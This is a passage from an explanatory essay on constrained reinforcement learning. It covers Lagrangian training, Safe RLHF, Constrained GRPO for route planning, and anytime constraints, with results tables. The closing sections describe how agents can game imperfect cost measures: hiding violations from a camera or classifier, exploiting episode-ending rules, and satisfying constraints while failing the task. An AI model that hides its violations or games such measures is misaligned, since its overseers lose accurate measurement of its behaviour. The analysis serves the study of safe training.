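| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

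Looking at the marker hardly interfered with reaching the goal, so every weight worked for that requirement. Lava was often in the way, so the agent walked through it if the penalty was too small and did badly on the task if the penalty was too large. The two successful combinations paired a marker weight of 0.1 with a lava weight of 2, and a marker weight of 0.25 with a lava weight of 1. A finer grid might have found a solution for all three requirements, but each added requirement multiplies the number of runs.

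The constrained method uses costs that are 1 when the character does something and 0 when it doesn't. The average cost is the share of time it spends doing that thing, so a designer can write "lava, at most 1%" without first training an agent to find a sensible limit. The designer can state the opposite requirement just as easily by swapping the 1s and 0s.

In one of their two changes to the usual Lagrangian training, Roy and colleagues rescaled the multipliers so that these and the weight on the main reward always added up to 1. To test this, they gave an agent an impossible requirement, never to touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps, then replaced it with a feasible one. With ordinary multipliers, the weight on the impossible requirement kept growing until the agent's performance collapsed, but training remained stable with the rescaled ones.

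The other change dealt with agents that obeyed the rules but did nothing useful. The method handled each requirement well on its own, but with five at once, including the three above, the agent met them all and failed the main task completely. The researchers therefore added success as another constraint, requiring the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. After 10 million steps, it met all five requirements and reached the goal. It learned fastest when the multiplier for success could also increase the weight on the main reward, which gives credit for partial progress.

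The method also worked in a larger world with buildings and uneven ground, where an agent satisfied four requirements after up to 50 million steps. This is good evidence that constraints can save designers a lot of tuning. The comparison slightly favours constraints because the penalty agents had no extra term for success, but those agents never managed to meet three requirements, while the constrained agents had to meet five.

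### From Safe RLHF to Constrained GRPO

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they want a model to be helpful without being harmful. *Safe RLHF* (2023) applied Lagrangian training to this problem. It changes ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback by collecting separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, then training a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. It then trains the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average cost below a limit.

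*BeaverTails* (2023) reports that this method lowered the cost scores of Alpaca-7B, an early open model, on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The cost model that produced these scores had also guided the training, so the lower scores show that the optimisation worked but are weak evidence that people would find the answers safer.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and replaces the limit on average cost with one that must hold with high confidence. Among later papers, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, while *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and trades off reward and cost as the model writes each answer.

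*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) adds constraints to GRPO, a widely used way to train large models. GRPO generates several responses to a prompt, then subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the spread of the scores. If a developer combines the reward and costs into one score before this step, the spread depends on all the multipliers, so raising the multiplier for one constraint can change the effective weight of the others. Constrained GRPO avoids this by rescaling the reward and each cost separately before combining them.

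The researchers trained a model with three billion parameters to plan routes for a car. The main reward covered progress, comfort and similar qualities. The constraints required the car to avoid causing a collision, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of scenes. These are results on difficult test scenes from real driving:

| Method | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Right direction | Progress | Overall score |
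|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Fixed equal weights | 90.8% | 66.1% | 90.0% | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Fixed weights, adjusted by hand | 93.2% | 76.5% | 97.1% | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Reward of 0 for any violation | 89.7% | 80.0% | 94.7% | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| Constrained GRPO | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.796 | 0.774 |
| PPO with Lagrange multipliers | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 0.721 | 0.737 |

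The agents with fixed weights made more progress than the original model by driving worse. A reward that dropped to 0 after any violation didn't help overall either, probably because it could leave the model with little to learn from, as a rubric veto can. Both methods with adjustable multipliers raised the overall score.

However, Constrained GRPO missed all three 99% targets on these scenes and hardly reduced collisions. On a second set of artificial scenes, which tested whether the car could correct its course, the three figures fell to 85.3%, 83.0% and 89.7%. The constraints apply only to the training scenes, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a model can satisfy a constraint there and still violate it on new cases. Penalties have the same weakness, but a stated target at least makes the shortfall easy to see.

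Constraints can also protect performance on the task itself. In a test on school mathematics problems, Girgis and colleagues rewarded short answers and made correctness a constraint. Their largest model, with seven billion parameters, got 88.7% of the answers right, using about 257 tokens per answer. A method without constraints used about 127 tokens per answer but got 76.8% right, evidently because it shortened answers at the expense of correctness.

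### Averages and individual violations

A limit on the average rate of violations still permits individual ones. A robot that tramples the same neighbour's flowers every day meets a 10% limit if it spares nine other gardens. The gardener may accept this for tulips, but a delivery robot that knocks over pedestrians on even 1% of its trips would be unacceptable.

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, studied a stricter requirement. With a budget of B, an anytime constraint is

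P(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ ≤ B at every step k) = 1

An anytime constraint requires that the total cost so far never exceed the budget, not even by bad luck. For example, a car driving to another city must not run out of fuel on the way, even if it would have enough on average. The best policy under a limit on average cost can provably violate an anytime constraint by any amount. Tightening the average limit to prevent this can make the policy arbitrarily worse than necessary.

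The solution adds the running cost to the state and removes any action that could exceed the budget, which leaves an ordinary Markov decision process that standard algorithms can solve. In the garden, a robot with a budget of ten tramplings in 100 trips would keep count and be unable to step into the bed after the tenth. With a budget of zero, it could never step into the bed. This is closer to Nozick's side constraint than anything else in this section because, like an action filter, it restricts the available actions and leaves the reward unchanged.

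The problem is hard in general. With just one budget, it already includes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. With two or more, even finding a policy that satisfies every budget is NP-hard. The problem is much easier when the costs are simple. If each violation counts as 1, the robot only has to remember a whole number.

Risk is a more serious difficulty for everyday norms, because neither an absolute limit nor an average one distinguishes accidents from deliberate damage. Suppose the path is slippery again, with a 1% chance that the robot skids into the flowers. With an absolute budget of 0, the robot has to stay at the gate because it might skid. A 1% limit on the average would let it take the path on every trip, but would also let a robot with a dry path trample the flowers on purpose once in every 100 trips.

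The designer could assign the cost to the decision to enter the bed instead of to the trampling. A budget of 0 would then rule out deliberate short cuts but allow the slippery path, which matches how people usually judge a courier. The designer would also have to decide which risks count as violations, and a robot that ran along an icy path would still incur no cost.

### Violations during training

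In Lagrangian training, an agent usually has to violate a constraint before it learns to respect it. The garden robot trampled the flowers throughout the first four rounds, while its multiplier was climbing from 0. Roy and colleagues deliberately let their agents break requirements for part of training, because agents that obeyed all the rules early on got stuck in useless behaviour. Violations do no harm in a simulator, but a robot learning in somebody's garden would destroy the flowers.

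Other methods keep the agent within its limits throughout. If the permitted settings have a simple mathematical form, training can return the model to the nearest permitted setting after every update. McMahan and Zhu's method allows only actions that fit the remaining budget. These approaches require knowing in advance which settings are permitted or how much of the budget each action might use. A robot that has never seen a flower bed, for example, doesn't know that stepping into one uses any of the budget.

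### Where the cost comes from

A constraint limits only the measured cost, which can be wrong. If the camera detects only half of all tramplings, a robot with a 10% limit can trample on 20% of its trips. A multiplier doesn't solve this, because it rises for as long as the measured cost exceeds the limit, so the agent benefits as much from hiding violations as from avoiding them. The costs in the driving and video game experiments came from programs that checked simulated behaviour, so these studies don't show what happens when an agent can hide its violations. Safe RLHF is more vulnerable to this problem because its cost model, like the moral classifiers, is a neural network that can make mistakes.

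Rules for what happens after a violation can also create bad incentives. McMahan and Zhu criticise earlier methods that end an episode when the agent exceeds its budget but let it keep the reward it has collected. If the most valuable action comes last, the agent can gain by taking it, even though this ends the episode.

Above all, a CMDP needs a cost function for the norm, and an unstated norm doesn't have one. If nobody thinks of the flowers, the robot will trample them while satisfying every constraint in its specification. Separating the constraint from the reward changes how much a norm counts, but the designer still has to find out what the norm is. Stories, human behaviour, moral classifiers and written principles could all supply a cost instead of a reward term, but the cost would have the same errors.

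The classifier's errors also affect which limits make sense. Hendrycks and colleagues set their moral classifier to flag 10% of harmless commands by mistake. An agent that behaved perfectly but chose its commands without regard to the classifier would exceed a 5% limit on flagged commands. Lagrangian training would keep raising the penalty until the agent learned to avoid some harmless commands.
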